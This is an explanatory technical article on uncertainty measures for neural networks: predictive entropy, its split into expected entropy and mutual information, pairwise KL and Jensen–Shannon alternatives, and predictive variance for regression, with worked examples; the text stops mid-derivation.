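# Predictive entropy and predictive variance as uncertainty measures for neural networks

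## How a network is made to give many predictions for one input

Predictive entropy and predictive variance measure how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. Predictive entropy is used for classification, where the output is one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, and predictive variance is used for regression, where the output is a number, such as the distance to a wall. Computing either one normally means running several versions of the network on the same input, then looking at the average of their predictions and how far they scatter. Each of these predictions is called a *pass*.

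*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates a practical use of uncertainty estimates with a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands the doubtful ones to a person. This arrangement fails if the network returns wrong digits without a warning.

### What a single network outputs

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

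In a classifier with K classes, the last layer produces K raw scores, f₁ to f_K, which can be negative or large. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability on the correct class. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) points out that this loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. So where training data is plentiful, a softmax output of 0.7 can be a fair estimate of how often that class occurs, though in practice the output is often too high.

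A regression network usually outputs a single number, and training minimises its squared error. That number carries no information about spread. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore use a network with two outputs, a predicted mean μ and a variance σ², and treat the true value y as a draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance. Up to a constant, the loss for one example is

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

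A larger σ² reduces the loss from a big error but increases the logarithmic term. If the squared error on a certain kind of input averages 4, the loss is lowest at σ² = 4. The network thus learns the size of the noise from ordinary training examples, without noise labels. This learned σ², called the *noise variance*, can be constant or vary with the input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, argue that noise variance that depends on the input matters most in vision, where a photograph of a featureless wall should give a much less certain depth estimate than one of a textured scene with strong vanishing lines.

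### Noise, ignorance and the single softmax vector

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put the chance at one half in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, as with the coin, comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty, as with the word, comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could in principle remove. For a neural network, label noise and overlapping classes cause aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises where the training data leaves many different settings of the weights equally plausible.

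The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the features and the model. Two classes may overlap when the only feature is one measurement. Adding another measurement may separate them, removing noise that looked irreducible. But the richer problem takes more data to learn, so epistemic uncertainty rises. The choice of model has a similar effect. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a straight line fitted to data that follow a quadratic curve. Some researchers count the line's large errors as aleatoric because no other line does better, while others don't because a curve would remove them. Some randomness remains under any model, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives radioactive decay as an example. For most data, though, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) is right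 to treat the split as a modelling convention. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes even the link between "epistemic" and "reducible".

A single softmax vector is one probability distribution over the classes, so it cannot distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. An output of one half for each of two classes fits the coin and the Swahili word equally well. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is unknown, where every bias is equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both.

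The problem gets worse away from the training data, where the softmax output can be close to 1 without justification. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. An input that is scaled up far enough enters a region that it never leaves. Each class score then grows linearly with the scaling at its own rate, so the gap between the top score and the rest widens without limit and the top probability tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which is a mild condition. It also assumes unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range.

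*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports on 30 networks of the same design, all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then run on photographs of house numbers. Some networks spread their softmax probabilities considerably more evenly across the classes than others did. A user with all 30 networks could measure this variation, but a user with only one could not tell how much of its result was an accident of training.

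### MC dropout

Training 30 networks is expensive, and the cheapest substitute makes do with one. *Dropout* is a common training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at every training step, so that the network does not come to depend on particular units. Normally engineers switch it off once training is over and scale the weights to compensate. In Monte Carlo dropout, or *MC dropout*, they leave it on. For a given input the procedure of Gal and Ghahramani runs as follows:

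1. Draw a random mask that keeps each unit with a fixed probability and sets the others to zero.
2. Run the input through the masked network and record the output. This is one pass.
3. Repeat with a fresh mask until there are T passes.
4. Average the outputs.

Monte Carlo dropout works with any network trained with dropout, without retraining, and the forward passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

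Their demonstration used a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits. They rotated a picture of a "1" in twelve steps and ran 100 passes on each picture. The predicted class was 1 for the first five pictures, 5 for the next two and 7 for the remaining five. For the middle pictures, the softmax output for a class could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the mask, which a single pass would not have shown.

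A Bayesian argument links random dropout masks to epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. In Bayesian statistics, the training data define a *posterior*, a probability distribution over all possible weights, rather than one best set of weights. The width of the posterior expresses epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, but Gal and Ghahramani show that ordinary dropout training amounts to fitting a simple approximation to the posterior of a related model, a deep Gaussian process. In this approximation, random columns of the weight matrices are zero, and each mask is one draw from it. How closely it matches the true posterior is a separate question.

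### Deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* consists of several complete networks, trained independently, that each make one prediction per input in a single pass. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give every member the same design and training data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They recommend five members by default. Optionally, they also train on slightly perturbed copies of the training examples, which smooths the predictions.

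Older ensemble methods often trained each member on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this and got worse results. A resample of the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data. Random initial weights produced enough variety without resampling. The usual explanation, which Gillis and Trappenberg endorse, is that networks with different initial weights reach different solutions that all fit the training data well, with poor solutions lying between them. The members agree on inputs where the data determines the answer, but can differ on others.

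The ensemble procedure needs no Bayesian theory, although researchers have since given it a Bayesian interpretation. Its drawback is that an ensemble of five networks takes five times the computing and storage of one.

### Weight samples from an approximate posterior

It is also possible to approximate the posterior explicitly and draw weights from it. The *Laplace approximation* is the simplest method of this kind, and it works on a network that somebody else has already trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe it in steps. Ordinary training, with the usual penalty on large weights, ends at some set of weights θ̂. In Bayesian terms this is a peak of the posterior. The user then computes how sharply the loss curves upward around θ̂ in every direction. These curvatures form a matrix H, the Hessian. Where the loss rises steeply, the data pins the weights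 down. Where it is nearly flat, the weights could shift a good deal without hurting the fit. So the user takes as the posterior a bell curve in weight space that is narrow in the steep directions and wide in the flat ones:

$$\theta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\; H^{-1}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

Each sampled θ_t defines a slightly different network, and each network gives one pass.

H is often too large to use in full, because it has a row and a column for every weight and a modern network may have billions of weights. Practical versions keep only part of the matrix, or treat only the last layer as uncertain and freeze the rest. Networks built from sampled weights can also predict poorly when H is approximated in the standard ways. Daxberger and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work, which replaces the network with its linear approximation around θ̂. The uncertainty in the weights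 then translates directly into a bell curve over the network's outputs. Sampling that curve can supply a classifier's passes, and regression needs no sampling because there is an exact formula.

Other methods fit a posterior over the weights during training, or draw samples by moving through weight space. They take more computation, but they also produce a set of weight vectors, and the network makes one pass with each.

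### Averaging the passes

From here on T is the number of passes, whether they come from masks, ensemble members or weight samples. In classification, pass t gives a vector of class probabilities p_t, and p_{t,k} is its entry for class k. In regression, pass t gives a predicted mean μ_t and a noise variance σ_t². The *predictive distribution* is the average of the output distributions over all passes. For a classifier this is simply the average probability of each class:

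$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,k}$$

For regression, the combined prediction is an equal mixture of T bell curves, and its mean μ̄ is the average of their means μ_t. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues approximate the mixture with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance. If a network has no variance output, every pass uses the same constant σ².

Averaging the passes hides whether they agree. With two classes and ten passes, the average is (0.5, 0.5) if all ten give (0.5, 0.5), but also if five give (1, 0) and five give (0, 1). In the first case, the passes agree that the classes are equally likely, while in the second, each pass is certain but half contradict the other half. Distinguishing these cases requires keeping each pass's output, which is a sample from a *second-order distribution*, a distribution over probability vectors.

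Any procedure that produces a set of passes can be combined with any measure that summarises such a set, and Gillis and Trappenberg organise their survey around this separation. Current software also separates the two steps. In *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a user first converts an ordinary model into one that can express uncertainty, then collects its predictions, and then picks a score. MC dropout, an ensemble and a Laplace approximation scatter their passes by different amounts on the same input, so a reported predictive entropy of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

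The table lists the measures. Shannon entropy, which appears in three rows, is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

| Measure | Input | Formula in words | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | averaged class probabilities p̄ | Shannon entropy of the average | classification |
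| Expected entropy | class probabilities p_t of every pass | Shannon entropy of each pass, then the average | classification |
| Mutual information | the p_t and their average p̄ | predictive entropy (Shannon entropy of p̄) minus expected entropy | classification |
| Between-pass variance | predicted means μ_t, or one class's probability p_{t,k} | average squared distance from the mean over passes | regression or classification |
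| Average noise variance | noise variances σ_t² | average over passes | regression |
| Predictive variance | predicted means μ_t and noise variances σ_t² | between-pass variance plus average noise variance | regression |

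## Entropy of the averaged class probabilities and its two parts

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a probability distribution is. An outcome with probability p carries a *surprise* of −log p, which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

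A class with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one bit equal to about 0.693 nats. For the output (0.9, 0.1), the surprise is 0.105 nats with probability 0.9 and 2.303 nats with probability 0.1, which gives an average, or entropy, of 0.325 nats. For (0.5, 0.5), the surprise is 0.693 nats for either class, so the entropy is also 0.693 nats.

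### Average the probabilities first

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that worked out much of the theory of MC dropout, gives the calculation, which puts the averages over the T passes into the entropy formula:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

Gal notes that this estimate is biased and that the bias shrinks as T grows. With few passes, the estimate is too low on average.

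The order of the steps affects the result. Suppose two passes on the same image give class probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). A programmer might average any of three quantities, and each choice leads to a different number.

| Averaged quantity | Averaged prediction | Result in nats |
|---|---|---|
| probabilities | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.611 |
| raw scores, before softmax | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.562 |
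| entropies of the two passes | none | 0.509 |

Only the first, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, is predictive entropy. The third is expected entropy, which is also useful. The second, which averages the raw scores, is usually a mistake. Averaging the scores is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to add up to one. A geometric mean is very sensitive to small values, so one extremely confident pass can dominate the result. If the first pass had given (0.999, 0.001), the averaged probabilities would be about (0.75, 0.25), with an entropy of 0.563, but the averaged scores would give (0.97, 0.03), with an entropy of only 0.137.

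In that last case the two passes have an average entropy of 0.351. Subtracting this from 0.137 would give a negative mutual information, which is impossible. The entropy of averaged probabilities can never fall below the average of the entropies, because mixing distributions only makes the outcome harder to predict. A clearly negative value therefore suggests that the code averaged the wrong thing.

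### The variation ratio and the top probability

Gal also describes an older measure of spread, the *variation ratio*. The user draws one label at random from each pass's class probabilities. If the most frequent label comes up f times in T draws, the variation ratio is 1 − f/T. As T grows, this tends to one minus the largest averaged probability, which the user can compute directly from the averaged probabilities without sampling noise. Recording each pass's most probable class instead of drawing a label can give the wrong ratio. For example, ten passes at (0.6, 0.4) would give 0, where the correct value is about 0.4.

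If the averaged probabilities are accurate, one minus the top probability is the chance that the predicted class is wrong. With two classes, this score ranks inputs in the same order as predictive entropy. With more classes, the rankings can differ because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. For example, the averaged prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) has a higher chance of error than (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), 0.5 against 0.4, but a lower entropy, 0.693 nats against 1.228. A user who only wants to know whether the predicted class is wrong has some reason to prefer the simpler score.

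The simpler score also splits into two parts. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, treat it as the counterpart of entropy when a prediction scores one for the right class and zero otherwise. Its noise part is one minus the average of each pass's top probability, and the remainder counts as model uncertainty. For passes at 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first of two classes, the total of 0.5 divides into 0.1 for noise and 0.4 for model uncertainty. But the model uncertainty is zero whenever all passes have the same top class. It is therefore zero for passes at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), while the entropy-based split gives 0.063 nats for their difference in confidence.

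### Deriving the split

The entropy-based split takes two steps of algebra. In the formula for predictive entropy, replace the first p̄ₖ by its definition as an average over passes:

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{t,k} \log \bar p_k$$

This is an average *cross-entropy*: the labels follow one of the passes, picked at random, but the surprise comes from the averaged probabilities. Next, write −log p̄ₖ as −log pₜ,ₖ plus log(pₜ,ₖ / p̄ₖ), which changes nothing, and collect the terms:

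$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{t,k} \log\frac{p_{t,k}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The inner sum in the last term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from pass t to the average. It is the extra surprise from relying on p̄ when the labels follow pₜ. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the mean of these divergences, so it is zero only when all passes give the same probabilities. Because expected entropy cannot be negative, mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy.

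The same quantity is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean KL divergence from several distributions to their average. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) uses it to measure how diverse an ensemble's members are. Another name, "mutual information", comes from a classical theorem that *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites as the basis of the split. The theorem states that the entropy of one random variable equals the entropy that remains once a second variable is known, plus the mutual information between the two. Here the first variable is the label and the second is the version of the network. The mutual information is therefore how much the entropy would fall, on average, from the predictive entropy to the expected entropy if we learned which version is the right one.

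### How researchers read the two parts

The entropy of the averaged class probabilities equals expected entropy plus mutual information for any set of probability vectors, so interpreting the two parts as noise and ignorance needs a further argument. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives one. If one version of the network were known to be correct, there would be no uncertainty about the model, so any entropy in its output would be aleatoric. Since nobody knows which version is correct, the natural estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is the average of that entropy over all plausible versions, which is the expected entropy. The rest of the total is mutual information, which counts as epistemic.

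Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give an example where the distinction matters. Some handwritten digits could be either a 1 or a 7. A good network splits its probability between the two classes in every pass, so predictive entropy is high and mutual information is low. A detector for unusual inputs that relied on predictive entropy would flag such a digit, although it is only sloppy handwriting of a familiar kind.

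Smith and Gal studied *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network confidently gives a wrong answer. The usual attacks raise the probability of a wrong class or lower that of the right one, which also lowers the predictive entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it has to fall as well. More generally, the split does not help when all passes are confidently wrong in the same way.

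How well the label "aleatoric" fits expected entropy also depends on how good the passes are. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that expected entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy of the true model. If every member of a badly trained ensemble outputs (0.5, 0.5) for a clear photograph of a cat, expected entropy is at its maximum and mutual information is zero. The split then attributes all the uncertainty to noise, even though better training would remove it.

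### A worked example with two classes

The table shows how the entropy splits into its two parts for four sets of four passes, in nats. With only two classes, the probability of the first class is enough to describe each pass.

| Probability of class 1 in each pass | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
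| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.611 | 0.325 | 0.286 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so they have the same predictive entropy. In the first row, all of this is expected entropy. In the second, each pass has an entropy of 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 comes from differences between the passes. The KL formula gives the same figure. For a pass at 0.9, the divergence from the average is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368, and for a pass at 0.1 it is the same by symmetry.

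In the third row, three passes agree and one differs, which moves the average to 0.7. The divergence from this average is only 0.116 for each of the three agreeing passes but 0.794 for the fourth, which accounts for about 70% of the mutual information. In the last row, the passes agree and are fairly confident, and the small remaining entropy counts as noise.

Gal's thesis contains a similar example, but some of its numbers are wrong. A network classifies a picture as a dog or a cat, and Gal considers three sets of passes: all give "dog" a probability of 1; all give it 0.5; half give it 1 and half give it 0. For the third set, the thesis gives 0.5 for the variation ratio, the predictive entropy and the mutual information. The variation ratio is correct, but the other two should be 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. So should the predictive entropy of the second set, which the thesis also gives as 0.5.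 These errors don't affect the point of the example, which is that only mutual information distinguishes the second set from the third, but anyone who tests code against these figures will think that correct code is broken.

### From choosing data to splitting uncertainty

The split comes from *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the inputs that a person should label next, and was in use there before anyone applied it to dropout networks. A natural choice is the input whose label would reveal the most about the model's parameters, a criterion statisticians had proposed as early as the 1950s. In its direct form, the criterion is the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over the parameters after the label is observed.

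In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point to two obstacles. The posterior often has so many dimensions that its entropy is impractical to compute. The algorithm would also have to update the posterior separately for every possible label of every candidate. With 10,000 unlabelled images and ten classes, that means 100,000 updates before a person labels any of them.

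Their solution relies on the symmetry of mutual information. Learning the label reduces uncertainty about the parameters by as much, on average, as learning the parameters reduces uncertainty about the label. The second row of the table gives an example. If the four passes are treated as four equally plausible models, the entropy over which model is right is log 4, or 1.386. If the label is class 1, Bayes' rule changes the models' probabilities to 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 1.018. Class 2 gives the same fall. The drop of 0.368 equals the mutual information in the table, which was computed from the class probabilities alone, without a Bayesian update.

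Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks inputs on which the average prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions. They applied it to Gaussian process classifiers, not neural networks. They also explain that predictive entropy is enough on its own when the noise is the same for every input, as an older regression method, maximum entropy sampling, assumes. Expected entropy is then constant, so leaving it out doesn't change which input ranks highest. In classification, expected entropy varies between inputs, so ranking by predictive entropy alone can keep selecting points near the boundary between two classes, where another label may add little information.

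Gal brought the formula to MC dropout five years later. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) explicitly labelled its two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. They studied regression, so they used differential entropy, the version for continuous outcomes, and estimated it from samples of the output. An extra random input let their networks represent noise of irregular shape.

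One test used 750 points from a curve whose noise varied along its length. The points were dense in three places and sparse in between. Mutual information correctly rose in the sparse stretches, but total entropy did not distinguish them. In another test, a simulated system sent an agent back to the start whenever it crossed one edge. Mutual information was highest near that edge, although data was scarcest elsewhere, because the abrupt jump made the behaviour there harder to learn. Epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on how hard the behaviour is to learn as well as on how much data lies nearby. Both tests were toy problems, using a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each.

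Smith and Gal then applied the split to image classifiers and used the names "predictive entropy" and "expected entropy" for the two terms whose difference is mutual information. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Smith and Gal with making the split popular.

### The average as a stand-in for the true model

A natural way to define epistemic uncertainty is as the KL divergence between the output of the network making the prediction and that of the unknown true network. This divergence measures the loss from using the wrong network. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, accept this idea but object to how mutual information applies it. Because the true probabilities are unknown, the formula uses the average of the passes instead. Each pass is a candidate for the truth, but the average may not match any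 of them.

Their example is a machine with a button that lights up either red or green. The user knows that the colour is always the same but has not yet pressed the button. One candidate model gives green a probability of 1, and the other gives it a probability of 0. Their average is one half, which describes a machine that picks a colour at random each time, a possibility the user has already ruled out.

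Schweighofer and colleagues therefore compare every pass with every other pass and leave the average out. The resulting measure is the expected *pairwise KL divergence*:

$$K = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, p_t)$$

Others had used pairwise KL divergence before. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) lists it as a measure of ensemble diversity, but adds that only mutual information divides the total cleanly. Schweighofer and colleagues show that this is wrong, because expected entropy and pairwise KL divergence also add up exactly to a total, the average cross-entropy over all pairs of passes. This total is larger than predictive entropy.

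Pairwise KL divergence equals mutual information plus *reverse mutual information*, which is the mean KL divergence from the average to each pass. Mutual information uses the same two distributions in the opposite order. For passes at 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, mutual information is 0.368 and reverse mutual information is 0.511, so the pairwise measure is 0.879 and the new total is 1.204. This identity gives the pairwise measure without comparing all the pairs.

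Different software may give different values, however. The formula above includes each pass's comparison with itself, which is always zero, and divides by T². Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) divide by T(T−1) instead, which raises the value from 0.879 to 1.172. For an ensemble of five, dividing by T(T−1) gives a value 25% larger.

Pairwise KL divergence can also distinguish inputs that have the same mutual information. Suppose the passes for one input give probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, while half the passes for another give 0.8 and the other half give 0.2. Both inputs have a predictive entropy of 0.693, an expected entropy of 0.500 and a mutual information of 0.193, but the pairwise measure is 0.500 for the first and 0.416 for the second. Schweighofer and colleagues consider such ties a weakness of mutual information. However, any single-number measure will produce some ties,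 and it isn't obvious which of these two inputs should be considered more uncertain.

### When a pass gives a class almost no probability

For the machine with the button, the pairwise measure is infinite because each candidate gives zero probability to a colour to which the other gives probability one. Schweighofer and colleagues defend this result by arguing that someone who had settled on the green model and then saw red would be infinitely surprised. Mutual information for the same machine is 0.693 nats, or one bit, which is the information a single press of the button would provide. Mutual information seems more sensible for deciding what to find out next. An infinite score also cannot rank two such inputs.

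Real softmax outputs are rarely exactly zero, but they can come very close. If three passes give (0.5, 0.5) and a fourth gives the second class a probability of one in a million, mutual information is 0.142 and pairwise KL divergence is 1.30. If the fourth pass instead gives that class a probability of one in a trillion, the averaged prediction is the same to six decimal places and mutual information is still 0.142, but pairwise KL divergence doubles to 2.59, even though nothing of practical importance has changed. If the computer rounds the tiny probability to zero, the programmer has to replace it with a small constant, and pairwise KL divergence then depends on which constant they choose.

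Gillis and Trappenberg argue that this problem gets worse on unfamiliar inputs, where ensemble members extrapolate independently of each other and a single unlikely class can dominate the score. They describe a remedy, which is to compare the passes in each pair by their Jensen–Shannon divergence instead:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_s, p_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_s + p_t)$$

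Each comparison is symmetric. It is also at most one bit, because m is at least half as large as either distribution and so no ratio inside the logarithm can exceed two. The average over all pairs is the expected *pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For passes at 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.184 nats, half the mutual information, because half of the sixteen comparisons are between identical passes.

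The remedy has no shortcut like the one for pairwise KL divergence, so its computation grows with the square of the number of passes. This hardly matters for an ensemble of five, which has ten distinct pairs, but 100 dropout passes have 4,950. The remedy also goes back to comparing passes with an average, although only of two passes at a time. Gillis and Trappenberg argue from the mathematical properties and leave open which measure detects unfamiliar inputs best.

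There is more evidence on pairwise KL divergence, and it is mixed. Schweighofer and colleagues compared it with mutual information on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One test was to tell ordinary ImageNet pictures from out-of-distribution ones, and another was to tell them from natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Each figure is the probability that an unusual picture gets a higher score than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

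| Source of the passes | Out-of-distribution: mutual information | Out-of-distribution: pairwise KL | Hard photographs: mutual information | Hard photographs: pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout in the last layer | 0.682 | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| ten last layers on one shared network | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| ten separate networks | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

The pairwise measure did clearly better when the passes shared most of their weights, but it had no advantage with ten separate networks, which gave the best mutual information scores in both tests.

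The 2024 paper by Schweighofer and colleagues, which used ensembles of ten networks on small-image datasets, gives the pairwise measure less support. When only the most certain predictions were kept, those chosen using mutual information were slightly more accurate than those chosen using pairwise KL divergence. In an active learning trial on handwritten digits, the pairwise measure and reverse mutual information performed worst. The paper repeats the objection to the average but grants that the average often works well in practice for neural networks, and that using it as the stand-in for the truth is the only option that guarantees finite scores. The objection is sound in theory, but so far it gives little reason to replace mutual information in a full ensemble.

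### Which network makes the prediction

The scores so far describe a whole set of passes, but many users run a single network and want to know how far to trust it. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an epidemic whose infection rate is unknown. One can ask how much the forecasts differ across all the rates that fit the early data, or pick one of those rates and ask how far its forecast is from the others.

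For the second question, they add two terms, the entropy of the chosen network's own output and the mean KL divergence from that output to those of the other plausible networks. In the worked example with passes at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, predictive entropy is 0.611 whichever network is in use. The KL divergence, which is the new epistemic term, is 0.439 for a user with one of the three majority networks and 1.318 for a user with the dissenting one. This difference makes sense because the dissenting network is more likely to be wrong if all four are equally plausible.

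Schweighofer and colleagues later generalised this into a framework with two choices, which model makes the prediction and which is treated as the truth. Each choice can be one given network, the average, or every pass in turn, giving nine combinations. Predictive entropy is the total for two of them. If a randomly picked pass makes the prediction and the average is treated as the truth, the total divides into expected entropy and mutual information as usual. If the average fills both roles, the total is the same, but all of it counts as aleatoric and none as epistemic. Most users of an ensemble predict with the average, whereas the standard split applies when a randomly picked member makes each prediction.

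In their experiments, matching the measure to the predicting model helped only a little. When a single network kept only its most certain predictions, its accuracy, averaged over different cut-offs, was 88.24% with the measure for a given network and 88.12% with ordinary predictive entropy. This difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

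## Variance across passes in regression

For a regression network, the simplest measure of uncertainty is how much the output varies from pass to pass. In their slides, Kendall and Gal reduce it to five lines of code: collect the outputs of ten dropout passes, then compute their mean and variance. The variance of these outputs is the between-pass variance:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2$$

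The variance across passes leaves out noise in the outcome. Suppose a network has trained on a great many throws of two dice to predict their total. Every pass outputs about 7, so the between-pass variance is close to zero, but the next total could be anything from 2 to 12, with a variance of 5.83. The small between-pass variance is accurate for the average total, which the network has largely learned, but far too small as a forecast of the next throw. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes the same limit for ensembles whose members each output only a mean. The spread of their outputs covers only model uncertainty.

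### A constant for the noise

Gal corrects the recipe for MC dropout by assuming that the outcome equals the network's output plus random noise, with the same noise variance for every input. Gal writes this variance as 1/τ, where τ is the *model precision*, and adds it to the spread of the passes:

$$\text{predictive variance} = \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2$$

The value of τ comes from the settings used in training. Dropout networks usually train with *weight decay*, a penalty of strength λ on large weights. In Bayesian terms, the penalty expresses a prior belief that the weights are small. Noisy data should count for less against that belief, so a strong penalty corresponds to a large noise variance. With N training examples and a probability p of dropping each unit, Gal's formula is

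$$\frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{2N\lambda}{(1-p)\,l^2}$$

The remaining quantity, l, is the *prior length-scale*, which expresses how far an input has to move before the output is expected to change much. For 1,000 examples, a weight decay of 0.0001, a dropout probability of 0.1 and a length-scale of 1, the noise variance is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The factor of 2 assumes a loss of half the average squared error. Many software packages leave out the half, and the factor of 2 must then be removed too, which halves the noise variance to about 0.11.

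Gal suggests choosing the weight decay and the dropout probability by testing several values on held-out data. The length-scale is harder to set. An engineer can pick it from the density of the inputs and a prior belief about how wiggly the function is, but doubling the length-scale cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so two people with the same trained network could report very different noise variances. Gal also suggests choosing the length-scale that gives held-out outcomes the highest probability. Once the weight decay and dropout probability are fixed, the length-scale affects only the noise variance, 1/τ, and not the trained network. Choosing it this way therefore amounts to fitting the noise variance directly to held-out errors, which seems safer.

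No constant noise variance works if the noise differs between inputs. Gal shows this with 24 points that lie exactly on a smooth curve and four very noisy points at its right-hand end. A variance large enough for the four noisy points is much too large for the rest of the curve.

### Adding the two variances

A network with a second output for the noise variance can handle such data. To find the variance of the resulting mixture of T distributions, imagine drawing an outcome y in two steps: pick a pass at random, then draw y from that pass's distribution. For any distribution, the average of y² equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so for pass t it is σ_t² + μ_t². Averaging over the passes and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

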